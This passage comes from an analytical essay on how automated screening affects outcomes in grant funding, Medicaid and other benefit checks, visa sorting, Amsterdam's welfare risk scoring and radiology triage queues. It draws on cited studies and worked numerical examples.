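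The models judge a new proposal by its statistical similarity to earlier ones whose scores the Foundation knows, not by criteria for good science. This can work well for a familiar kind of project, such as another study of a common tumour, because there are many earlier examples, good and bad. A study of hospital infections based on interviews with cleaners may have no close match. Without examples of good studies of this kind to learn from, the models may class it with weak proposals that happen to use similar language.

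The scores they learn from are also fairly crude. Reviewers score proposals from 1 to 8, but for the 2023 round the bottom class was anything below 5.54 and the top class anything above 6.19. A difference of less than a point in reviewers' taste could therefore change a proposal's training label from top to bottom. Interviews also change the order. In 2020, the average proposal moved almost four places out of 12 between the remote scores and the panel's ranking.

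Requiring all three models to agree protects against one model's quirks, but much less against a gap in the data they share. The human reviewers may have the same gap. The Foundation picks reviewers who know what kind of project usually wins, and both winners they discarded looked very different from that. One had also drawn mixed reviews in the real competition because some experts thought its impact was too local.

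The models had passed the other proposal, but two people screened it out after a quick look at the file. They made that decision without the AI's help, though they knew an algorithm had flagged most of the proposals they were reading. Both projects got through full peer review and interviews, so part of the risk to unusual work comes from screening quickly, whether people or AI do it.

Retraining could make the problem worse. The Foundation plans to retrain the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include proposals the filter removed, even though these have no scores. If one of them was an excellent but unusual project, the next model will learn that similar projects are weak.

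Past scores can reflect other biases too. Sandström and Thelwall tested language models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. An earlier study of the same applications had found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that predicted those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias. The "la Caixa" Foundation looked for such biases before its trial and found no systematic ones, but its reviewers still worried that a model might pick up gender or mother tongue from the text.

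In 2024, applicants couldn't contest a removal that the two reviewers had confirmed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, writing that year, considered this a major concern and wanted the Foundation to introduce an appeal. The system does produce charts showing which sections of a proposal raised or lowered its score. In one example, leaving out the ethics section improved the score. Such a chart would show an applicant which section lowered the score, but not what to change in it.

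### A scope check that lost more

An Indian study tested something closer to an admissibility check (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026, *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*). The funding programme wanted policy-oriented research more than technology-oriented research, and its screening committee chose 323 of 959 proposals as fitting well enough to go to expert peer review. The study compared those choices with two automated methods. One matched each proposal's stated objectives against hand-written lists of keywords. The other used a language model to judge whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes.

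| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 | 244 |
| Committee's choices kept | 255 (78.95%) | 148 (45.82%) |
| Committee's choices lost | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejects let through | 115 | 96 |

The language model would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to see. If those proposals were as good on average as the committee's other choices, more than half of the eventual awards would have gone to different people. So checking scope, which sounds more procedural than predicting merit, could have changed far more awards than the "la Caixa" filter.

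The language model kept 126 fewer proposals than the keywords did, but this strictness explains only part of the gap between the two methods. If the model had kept 126 more, 107 of them would have had to be committee choices for it to match the keywords. That seems very unlikely, because only about a quarter of the proposals it rejected were committee choices.

The result is still weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model they used. They also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and the rules may have caused some of the 175 losses. The keyword lists came from people who knew the programme's priorities, and the paper includes no test on new proposals. A current model given the full text and a better description of the programme might do much better.

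The benchmark is also limited, because the committee decided which proposals went to peer review, not which were funded, and nobody knows which projects would have produced good science. The study also doesn't report how often a second committee would have made the same choices. It does at least measure the software's influence against a human baseline.

A cautious funder could have combined the two methods, much as the "la Caixa" Foundation combines its three models, and excluded a proposal only when both rejected it. That rule would have excluded 495 proposals, including at most 68 that the committee chose. The loss might have been far smaller, depending on how many of those 68 the language model would have passed.

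### Checking for a budget and picking a shortlist

AI seems to do better when the rule leaves less to interpret. MIT Solve, a programme that backs social entrepreneurs, piloted AI in its selection process. MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* reports that AI was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and alignment with funding priorities, including whether proposals contained the required elements.

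Checking for a required element is a true completeness check, and its mistakes are usually easy to fix. Checking alignment with a funder's priorities is less straightforward. MIT Solve's examples are stated geographic and programmatic areas, and software can easily detect that a project in Kenya is outside a call for Latin America. The Indian programme required a judgement about whether research was mainly about policy or technology. A funder that calls both tasks "alignment" could badly misjudge the risk of losing good proposals.

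Stanford Impact Labs, which funds partnerships between researchers and organisations working on social problems, tested AI on more than 200 past applications. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, its account of the test, says the AI was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that had won funding. The AI cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the human reviewers.

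This was shortlisting on merit, so it is weak evidence about software that checks for missing budgets. Software that matches generalist reviewers can still lose some winners, since generalists miss some too. But a funder that already uses generalists to make its first cut has a decent argument for switching at that loss rate, especially if people read the doubtful cases.

### More applications, stricter filters

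Funders are under growing pressure to screen out some proposals before full review. Applications to 12 funders rose by 57% on average between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. Growth ranged from 14% at the British Academy to 142% for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* by the Research on Research Institute, which carried out the study with University College London.

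AI probably explains part of the increase. Writing a proposal used to take weeks, which discouraged people from applying for grants they were unlikely to get. An AI agent can now find a call, read the rules and write a draft with little effort from the researcher, so someone who once applied to one funder may as well apply to five. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the study, caution that it isn't yet possible to determine how much of the growth is due to AI.

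Funding is also a factor. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants halved. Together these changes would cut the success rate by nearly three-quarters, and part of that drop predates ChatGPT. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win them.

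The number of reviewers hasn't kept up with the number of applications. UKRI told Sandström and Thelwall that people turn down nine out of ten of its review requests. A funder with twice as many applications and the same number of reviewers has to accept delays, ask for less from each review, or screen out more proposals before review.

Filters that remove only clearly weak proposals are also becoming less useful, because AI makes nearly every proposal look competent. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a study of Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships, found that only about 5% of proposals now score below the quality threshold of 70%, down from about 20% in previous years. If applications grew by 142% over the same period, then for every 80 proposals that used to clear the threshold, about 230 do now. To get back to 80, a filter would have to reject proposals that reviewers consider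 good.

Something similar will probably happen to completeness checks. An AI that can draft the science can also fill in the budget table and keep to the word limit, so fewer applications will have formal defects. This helps applicants without a grants office, but it also means the check will remove fewer proposals. A funder that relied on it to limit the number of proposals may be tempted to start screening for scope or predicted merit.

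AI-written applications could also make it harder for unusual ideas to pass a filter like the "la Caixa" Foundation's. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of American proposals in which heavier use of language models went with less original ideas. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health, but that there was no such effect at the National Science Foundation. If most applicants drift towards what won before, a filter trained on past scores will let them through, and someone with an unusual idea will stand out even more.

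### What UKRI has found so far

UKRI is testing an initial triage in which its staff screen applications and can turn some down without peer review ("desk rejection"). Partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland are taking part. The results could provide a human baseline against which to compare any later use of AI.

UKRI has also given researchers access to past applications so they can test AI on them. One project, described in the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, set out to test AI in four roles, including triaging low-quality proposals. A sister project at the University of Sheffield planned to simulate review processes that include AI scores.

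The first large set of results comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), which tested six freely downloadable language models on 2,267 applications from 2023 in social science, engineering and physical science. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

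They then compared rankings, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers, so the model was only slightly worse than a typical reviewer at predicting another reviewer's ranking. The model agreed much less with members of the final panels than they agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.38.

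If the model had to pick the better of two proposals, it would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Thelwall and colleagues consider this too weak to replace the final panel but suggest that it might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

How safe that is depends largely on how many proposals the funder wants to reject. Suppose a funder can review 500 proposals a year and uses scores like these to reject the rest. The table shows estimates of how many of the strongest 10% of proposals it would lose. The estimates assume a correlation of 0.26 and bell-shaped score distributions, and treat the reviewers' average as the correct measure of a proposal's quality.

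| Applications received | Share the filter has to stop | Strongest tenth lost if it stops proposals at random | Strongest tenth lost if it uses the model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 667 | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 75% | 58% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. When applications rise from 667 to 1,000, the share of the strongest proposals lost rises from about one in eight to almost one in three. That 50% increase in applications is slightly less than the average growth at the 12 funders. A funder could therefore test a filter in a year with few applications, find the losses acceptable, and later lose more than twice as large a share with the same software.

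These figures probably understate how well current AI could do, because the researchers had only two sections of each application and UKRI's security rules limited them to models that could run offline. But reviewers disagree with each other so much that even a perfect model couldn't match their scores very closely.

A fixed score cutoff would also work differently for Gemma than for reviewers, whose scores were lower on average and varied almost three times as much. Rejecting everything below 4 out of 6 would eliminate roughly a third of the proposals if reviewers scored them, but almost none if Gemma did. A funder would therefore have to use Gemma's ranking instead, which means deciding in advance what share to reject, however good the applications are that year.

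CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of cybersecurity researchers, has already tried a large cut. It had about £580,000 to distribute, and its *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* invited proposals on broad themes such as trust and human–AI collaboration. A clerk could check most of the conditions in CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026). For example, applicants had to be full members of the network and work for an organisation that can receive UKRI grants.

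The network then used an AI "triage", with no rescue stage, to reject half of the proposals before any person had seen them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed in September. If the tool ranked proposals about as well as Gemma did, it would have removed around three in ten of the strongest, though it may have ranked them better or worse.

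After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The reassessment will give it the same kind of evidence that the "la Caixa" Foundation gathered deliberately in 2022. If CRANE publishes the figures, other funders will be able to see how many of the final winners came from the half that the filter had rejected.

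## Benefits and visas: requirements that some eligible people fail

A check on a benefit claim can reject eligible people even when it makes no mistake, whereas the grant filters lost good proposals mainly by misjudging them. Suppose a state offers health insurance to adults who work at least 80 hours a month, and gives them 30 days to prove it. Rosa and Tom both work 100 hours. Tom works in a supermarket, and the state finds his wages in payroll records. Rosa cleans houses for six families who pay her in cash, so she needs a signed letter from each. Two of the families are away, and she misses the deadline. The check correctly finds too little proof in her file, and she loses her insurance even though she works as much as Tom.

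This programme requires people to work and to prove it by a deadline, but only the work requirement describes the people the programme is meant to help. *Administrative burden* is the effort it takes to get something from the state, including something a person is entitled to. The public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide it into learning about a programme, complying with its demands, and bearing the stress or stigma. These burdens are heavier for some people than for others, so a rule that treats everyone alike can still change who gets the benefit.

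### When Social Security offices closed

The clearest evidence comes from closings of US Social Security Administration field offices, which involved no AI. The agency pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working, and its field offices help them apply. When an office closes, the medical standard stays the same, but getting help becomes harder. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used these closings to measure what happens when applying takes more effort. They present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random, which makes it less likely that something else explains the results.

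Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. If the closings had discouraged strong and weak claims equally, the two figures should have been about the same. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

Deshpande and Li also give the decline as 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per zip code per quarter. Those figures imply that an area normally had about 33 applications and 16 approvals, so about half succeeded. They also imply that nearly 80% of the missing applications would have succeeded. That rate is probably somewhat too high, because some people may have applied without help and lost a claim they would otherwise have won. An earlier version of the study found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 11% fewer applications and 13% fewer recipients, according to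 Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it’s harder to apply?*

By contrast, the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious application can improve a programme by putting off people who need it less. Someone who could earn $50 an hour won't queue all morning for a small payment, but someone with no other income will. The government can therefore direct money to people in need without measuring need precisely.

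This argument works if the burden is greater for better-off people. An hour in a queue may be, but a complicated form is often harder for people who are worse off. An accountant might finish it in 20 minutes, while someone with a brain injury might need two days and help from a relative. In an appendix to the study, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model gives the opposite result if applying is hardest for people with less ability. The disability results fit that version better, although people with the most severe conditions seem to have been less affected than those with moderate ones.

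This counts against premise 2, the claim that a check which ignores merit leaves the successful cases unchanged. But the study also supports an argument for automation, because crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than longer journeys or a lack of information. Software that cleared the simple claims might have shortened the queues and brought some of the missing applicants back.

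### The Medicaid renewals of 2023 and 2024

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, shows how much automation can help, and whom it misses. During the pandemic, federal law stopped states from removing most people. From April 2023 the states had to check everyone again, usually like this:

1. Software compares the eligibility rules with income and other data that the state already has. If the person clearly qualifies, the state renews their coverage without asking them for anything (an *ex parte* renewal).
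2. If the data don't settle the matter, the state sends the person a form and asks for documents.
3. If the person replies in time, the state decides whether they still qualify. If not, their coverage ends, which officials call a procedural termination.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* that states renewed Medicaid coverage for over 56 million people and ended it for over 25 million. Using KFF's figures, Becker's Dental reported in *Medicaid disenrollment surpasses 25M* that 69% of the people removed in states with available data lost coverage for procedural reasons. If the same share applied in every state, about 17 million people lost their insurance without the state finding that they no longer qualified.

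Some of the people who lost Medicaid for not returning a renewal form had ignored it because they had a better job and new insurance. Others never received it. KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* cites outdated addresses and confusing renewal packets as causes, and warns that many of these people may still have been eligible. Nobody counted how many were, because states had no returned forms from which to assess their eligibility.

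CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, assumes in its rule *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) that about half of procedural terminations in recent routine renewals involved people who met the programme's requirements. As a rough estimate, applying that share to the 2023 and 2024 renewals, which were less routine, gives more than eight million wrongful exclusions.

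The removal rate also varied by state. It was above 50% in five states, including Texas and Montana, and below 20% in another five, including California and North Carolina. The states' populations and income limits differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The automatic first step made renewal much easier for most people. Of those who kept their coverage, 61% did so ex parte. The step uses ordinary rule-based software, which might compare a wage record with an income limit, and needs no AI. It helps people with steady jobs and complete records, but those with irregular work or a recent change of address still have to do the paperwork.

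Such software can also apply the wrong rule. Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents can, but some states' systems tested the household as a whole. If the data could not confirm the parents' eligibility, the state sent a form for the whole family. If nobody returned it, the children lost coverage even though the state's own data showed they qualified. Federal regulators issued an order in 2023 aimed particularly at protecting children, according to Healthcare Dive, and officials said nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Unlike Rosa's missing letters, this was a fault in the software, which a programmer could fix once somebody noticed it.

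### Proving 80 hours of work

Many Americans will soon face Rosa's problem. Under a 2025 budget law, most adults who joined Medicaid through its expansion under the Affordable Care Act must show at least 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity, or an income of at least $580 a month. *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements* (Franco, 2026) lists exemptions for pregnant women, certain caregivers and people who are "medically frail", among others. States first look for evidence in their own data. If they find none, they must send the person a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove compliance or an exemption.

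CMS estimates that under this procedure, about nine of every 100 adults in the group will lose coverage because they don't comply, and about six more will lose it because of paperwork, even though they comply or are exempt. The people removed over paperwork would make up two in five of all those removed, or about 1.3 million of the roughly 3.2 million who would lose coverage each year.

CMS defends the requirement with a version of the targeting argument. It says that people enrolled fraudulently are unlikely to reply to a request for documents, and that people with insurance through an employer may not bother. Fraud explains little of the 1.3 million, because CMS based that part of its estimate on people who meet the programme's requirements. The point about employer insurance is stronger, because losing Medicaid does less harm to someone who has other insurance.

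Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work requirements early, for new applicants in May 2026 and existing members in July. The state's Medicaid director said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the policy would help people move towards economic stability. But more than 18,000 people lost coverage in 2018 under Arkansas's earlier requirements, according to Hoodline's *Sooner State Bets on Bots to Police Medicaid Work Rules* (2026), and Franco notes that researchers found no measurable increase in employment.

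Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or failed to get it in the first few months. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state requested. The centre treats this as proof of a red-tape problem, but the figure doesn't show how many of them qualified, because someone who doesn't work would also have nothing to send. Nebraska listed another 4,434 applicants as not getting coverage for "any other reason" and hasn't explained what that category covers.

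The successful renewals may be more informative. Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the activity requirement, and 97% passed the $580 income test, which a state can often check from wage records. Only about 70 people qualified in another way, such as by studying or volunteering. Either few people in Nebraska need those alternatives, or the people who need them have trouble proving their activities.

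Illness is hard to prove too. Nebraska has a nearly 300-page list of diagnosis and treatment codes, and automatically exempts people whose past medical claims include a listed code. This rule-based lookup works well for people who see doctors regularly, but a new applicant has no Medicaid claims to search. Nebraska lets such people declare their condition themselves, but under the federal rule this option is temporary, and at least six states will require documents showing that someone is too sick to work, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026). Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a Nebraskan with cancer who received notice that he had lost coverage, although CMS generally expects cancer to qualify for an exemption.

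### Where AI would fit into the work checks

Most of the automation in these checks is not AI. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed states from January to March 2026 and found that six planned to use AI for the work requirement and 21 had not decided. Of the six, five planned to use it to process documents and improve data matching, two to search medical claims for relevant codes, and three to deal directly with the public.

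Officials in New Mexico, one of the six, plan to use AI to help verify payslips, volunteers' timesheets and class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. They say that "AI is not making decisions", Hoodline reports. This is almost exactly the restriction that premise 2 is meant to justify, but how reassuring it is depends on what happens to someone whose timesheet the AI can't read.

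Suppose a state covers 100,000 people who all meet the requirement, and its software verifies 70% of them from existing records. The state asks the other 30,000 for documents. One in five never replies, so 6,000 people lose coverage. AI reads the documents from the remaining 24,000 and wrongly rejects 3%, or 720 people. Perfect document-reading software would let those 720 keep coverage. But if the state found enough new records to verify 80% of people at the start, about 2,240 fewer would lose coverage with the same AI, because 10,000 fewer would have to send documents.

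The 70% figure is realistic. State officials in Tolbert and colleagues' focus groups expected data matching to verify between 60% and 80% of current members. They worried most about gig workers, people who are homeless and those who are medically frail. Officials in one state doubted that the available products could supply data on these groups, and reading documents better doesn't solve that problem.

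AI could still help Rosa. A language model can read a crumpled, handwritten letter that older software would reject, and could tell her at once that the letter lacks a date. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who favour using AI to extract facts from documents and approve clear cases, with staff handling the uncertain ones. They consider it riskier for judging medical frailty, because CMS asks whether a condition significantly impairs a person's ability to work, and answering that takes much more than finding a diagnosis in a file.

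They also point to a financial incentive. From 2029, states face penalties if their eligibility error rate exceeds 3%, but only keeping ineligible people enrolled counts as an error. States therefore have a reason to require their software to be very certain before approving someone, which makes approval harder for eligible people whose evidence is less clear.

States have a good opportunity to find out how many eligible people their software would exclude. In November 2026 the federal government let them delay removing people from Medicaid until July 2027. They must decide whether to delay by 11 December (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). States can use the delay to test and improve their systems without ending anyone's coverage for failing the work requirement (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements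 for six months*). They could run the software on real cases and contact a sample of the people it would have removed. They would learn far more from this than from counting missing forms.

### The EU Settlement Scheme

The UK had already used automatic record checks on millions of people. After Brexit, EU citizens living in the UK had to apply to the EU Settlement Scheme to keep their right to stay. If they gave a National Insurance number, software searched tax and benefits records for signs that they had lived in the country. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI.

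Someone with five years of continuous residence could get *settled status*, which is permanent. If the records showed less, the applicant could upload other evidence, such as bank statements or letters from a landlord, or accept *pre-settled status*, which originally lasted five years. A failed record check therefore made more work for the applicant but didn't mean refusal. Some people who qualified for settled status may have accepted pre-settled status because it was quicker.

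People with pre-settled status, unlike those with settled status, generally had to meet further conditions to claim benefits such as Universal Credit, which supports people who are out of work or on low pay. Somebody who skipped the extra paperwork for settled status in 2019 might have learned of these conditions only after losing a job.

The check worked better for employees with unbroken tax records than for people who had been supported by a partner, cared for relatives or worked for cash. As first designed, it also didn't search records of Child Benefit, which is mostly received by women. A mother who had spent five years at home in Leeds could have lived there as long as her employed husband but, unlike him, had to find documents to prove it. This happened without any rule against mothers, because the designers had chosen records in which some residents were easier to find.

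The scheme still has a strong defence. Under the older system, EU citizens who wanted to document permanent residence had to complete an 85-page form and supply years of evidence. Compared with that, the automatic check removed a burden from many applicants and added none for those it missed. By this standard, its influence was mostly helpful, though uneven.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has since made the consequences less severe. In December 2022 the High Court ruled that people could not lose their residence rights simply for failing to make a second application. The Home Office now extends pre-settled status automatically, and in 2025 it began using government records to move some eligible people to settled status without an application. People with few government records are again the least likely to be moved automatically, but they keep their right to live in the country.

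### Sorting visa applications in the UK and Canada

For several years until 2020, the Home Office also used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red by risk. It appears to have relied on preset rules rather than machine learning. Nationality was one of the factors, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered higher risk. An applicant couldn't have known about the list in advance or done anything about it.

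Officers decided every visa application, and the Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated work. But officers scrutinized applications rated red more closely and reviewed those rated green more quickly. Nobody failed a formal requirement because of the rating, but officers could be much more doubtful of a red-rated applicant than of a green-rated one with the same bank balance and travel plans.

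The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the legal non-profit Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that it reinforced its own results, because past refusals helped determine which nationalities went on the list. Suppose officers find a reason to refuse 10% of green applications but 20% of red ones, only because they look harder at the red ones. A nationality that starts out red will then have twice the refusal rate of one that starts out green, which seems to justify keeping it red.

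The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 and promised a redesign without accepting the claims, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the tool was legal. The case also produced no good estimate of how many people were refused a visa because of the tool. Such an estimate would have required a randomised experiment.

Canada's immigration department uses machine learning to sort visitor visa applications. The department began with applications from China and India in 2018, and in 2022 extended the system to visitor visa applications from outside Canada generally. The software uses patterns in past decisions to identify simple applications, which it can find eligible without an officer's assessment. An officer still checks for criminal records and security risks, which Canadian law confusingly calls "admissibility". The system can't refuse anyone or recommend refusal, so an applicant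 who doesn't fit the pattern goes to an officer.

This is safer than stopping applications automatically, but deciding eligibility for a visitor visa involves much more than checking that the application is complete. Officers have to be satisfied that the visitor will leave at the end of the stay, which is much of the decision. A model trained on their approvals will probably favour people with familiar travel histories and steady incomes. A first-time traveller with an unusual job may be just as likely to go home, but has to wait for an officer to reach that conclusion. If the time saved on simple cases lets officers get to the others sooner, that traveller could still be better off than before.

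### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to identify applications for social assistance, a basic income for people with little money, that deserved further investigation. The system didn't approve or reject anyone. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because authorities had wrongly branded thousands of parents as fraudsters in an earlier national scandal over childcare benefits.

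The machine-learning model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists family composition, income, assets and earlier claims among the information the model used. It gave each application a risk score that estimated how likely the application was to need investigation, which went beyond a procedural check. An employee of the city's enforcement department then examined the high-scoring applications.

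By most standards the city did this well. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city chose an explainable model, hired academics and consultants, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. When early tests revealed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the training data to correct it. It then analysed the corrected model and found little sign of bias on almost all the sensitive characteristics it examined.

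The correction had worked on old cases, but when the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, the bias returned in a different form. The first version had wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, while the pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing the model and the outcomes of flagged applications. The city ran the outcome tests itself and returned only totals, to protect applicants' data.

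Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check was also no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. That removed the main reason for accepting its faults, and the city cancelled it under growing political pressure. In a magazine account reprinted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Koning, who worked on the project, saw it as progress towards a fairer system, while de Zwart, a critic, thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights.

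An investigation can bring new document requests and deadlines, which some eligible people will miss. A false alarm can therefore do harm, although the city might reasonably have regarded it as a minor mistake because a caseworker could clear the applicant. Suppose one in ten honest applicants under investigation misses a deadline for a document and loses the claim. If the model wrongly flags 30% of the honest applicants in one group and 15% in another, then 3% of the first group and 1.5% of the second lose a benefit they qualify for. Equal treatment at the later stage wouldn't close this gap, as with the large and small universities.

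## Medical triage: influence through order and access

Like Amsterdam's Smart Check, medical triage software rejects nobody. It can still harm patients, because some conditions get worse while a patient waits. It can also affect who reads a patient's scan, and how closely.

This software does much more than check admissibility, because deciding that a head scan probably shows bleeding is a medical judgement that a clerk couldn't make. But hospitals can still reassure people, much as courts and funders do, that the software only sorts the cases and a person decides each one. Medicine is a good place to test that claim because researchers can measure how long patients waited and sometimes what happened to them.

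### One radiologist and a busy queue

Suppose one radiologist reads head scans, spends an average of ten minutes on each, and is busy 90% of the time. Scans arrive at random. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 90 minutes on average.

The hospital then installs an AI that flags 20% of scans as possible bleeds, and the radiologist reads those first. Maria and David both have a bleed, but the AI flags only Maria's scan. Flagged scans like Maria's now wait an average of 11 minutes, and unflagged scans like David's wait an average of 110.

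Queueing theory gives these figures as follows:

1. When a scan arrives, the radiologist has nine minutes left on the current scan, on average. (The figure is ten minutes if the radiologist is busy, which is true 90% of the time, and zero otherwise.)
2. With reading in order of arrival, the average wait is those nine minutes divided by the share of time the radiologist is free: 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90.
3. Only flagged scans can be ahead of Maria's in the queue. They take up 18% of the radiologist's time (20% of 90%), so her wait is 9 ÷ 0.82, or about 11.
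4. David's scan waits for everything already in the queue and for any flagged scans that arrive later. His wait is 9 ÷ (0.82 × 0.1), or about 110.

The model assumes a single radiologist who always finishes the current scan before starting a flagged one. It also assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few very long ones, and that flagged scans take no longer to read than others. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a similar model in which flagged scans interrupt the radiologist. With interruptions, Maria would wait about two minutes and David about 112.

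David waits ten times as long as Maria, but only 20 minutes longer than he would have without the AI. If the AI catches nine in ten bleeds, the average wait for a patient with a bleed falls from 90 minutes to about 21. Most hospitals would accept that tradeoff, even though it leaves David worse off. The average wait over all scans remains 90 minutes because the radiologist has the same amount of work.

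In a quieter department, the AI makes much less difference. If the radiologist is busy half the time, scans read in order of arrival wait ten minutes. With the AI, flagged scans wait about six minutes and the others 11.

A developer might try to protect patients like David by making the AI flag more scans. This catches more bleeds, but it also lengthens the wait for any bleed that the AI still misses:

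| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 164 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes | 321 minutes |

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation based on data from a Hamburg hospital. AI sorting cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, or almost 20 hours. A more cautious setting, which missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%, raised the longest time slightly further, to 1,293 minutes. A maximum wait, after which any X-ray moved to the front of the queue, cut the longest time to 979 minutes and added only about three minutes to the average.

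### Triage software in radiology departments

The FDA has a separate category for this software, called computer-aided triage and notification, and authorised the first product in 2018 for suspected strokes. The regulation defining the category says the software does not remove cases from a reading queue, but an unflagged scan can still wait longer.

*A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (Wismüller and Stockmaster, 2020) describes a small randomised trial of how AI flags affect reporting times. An AI checked 620 head scans at a hospital in Rochester, New York, and flagged 122 as possible bleeds. The system randomly hid about half of the flags from the radiologists. Scans with visible flags were reported after 73 minutes on average, compared with 132 minutes for those with hidden flags.

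A scan with a hidden flag had the same place in the queue as a bleed the AI had missed, so the 132 minutes is a rough guide to how long someone like David would wait. The bleeds an AI actually misses, however, are probably smaller and harder to see.

A larger study of AI triage for brain bleeds found no benefit. Reports on scans with a bleed took 147 minutes without AI and 150 with it, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

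Differences in workload may explain much of this disagreement. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared reporting times at a Chicago hospital before and after it began using AI to flag blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average reporting time for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. At night and on weekends it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a drop that could easily be due to chance. New scans of all kinds arrived about every two minutes during working hours and every three minutes at other times.

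The researchers' queueing model predicted both results fairly well. It also predicted that adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have almost eliminated the time the AI saved. So a hospital can change the software's influence by hiring another radiologist.

Another possible reason is that staff already read the most urgent scans first. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, describes a study in which flagged outpatient scans were reported after 70 minutes instead of 674, while there was no significant change for emergency patients. The review found only two studies that had used AI to sort brain scans before a radiologist read them. Neither had examined how much this delayed the unflagged scans, or whether the delay harmed anyone.

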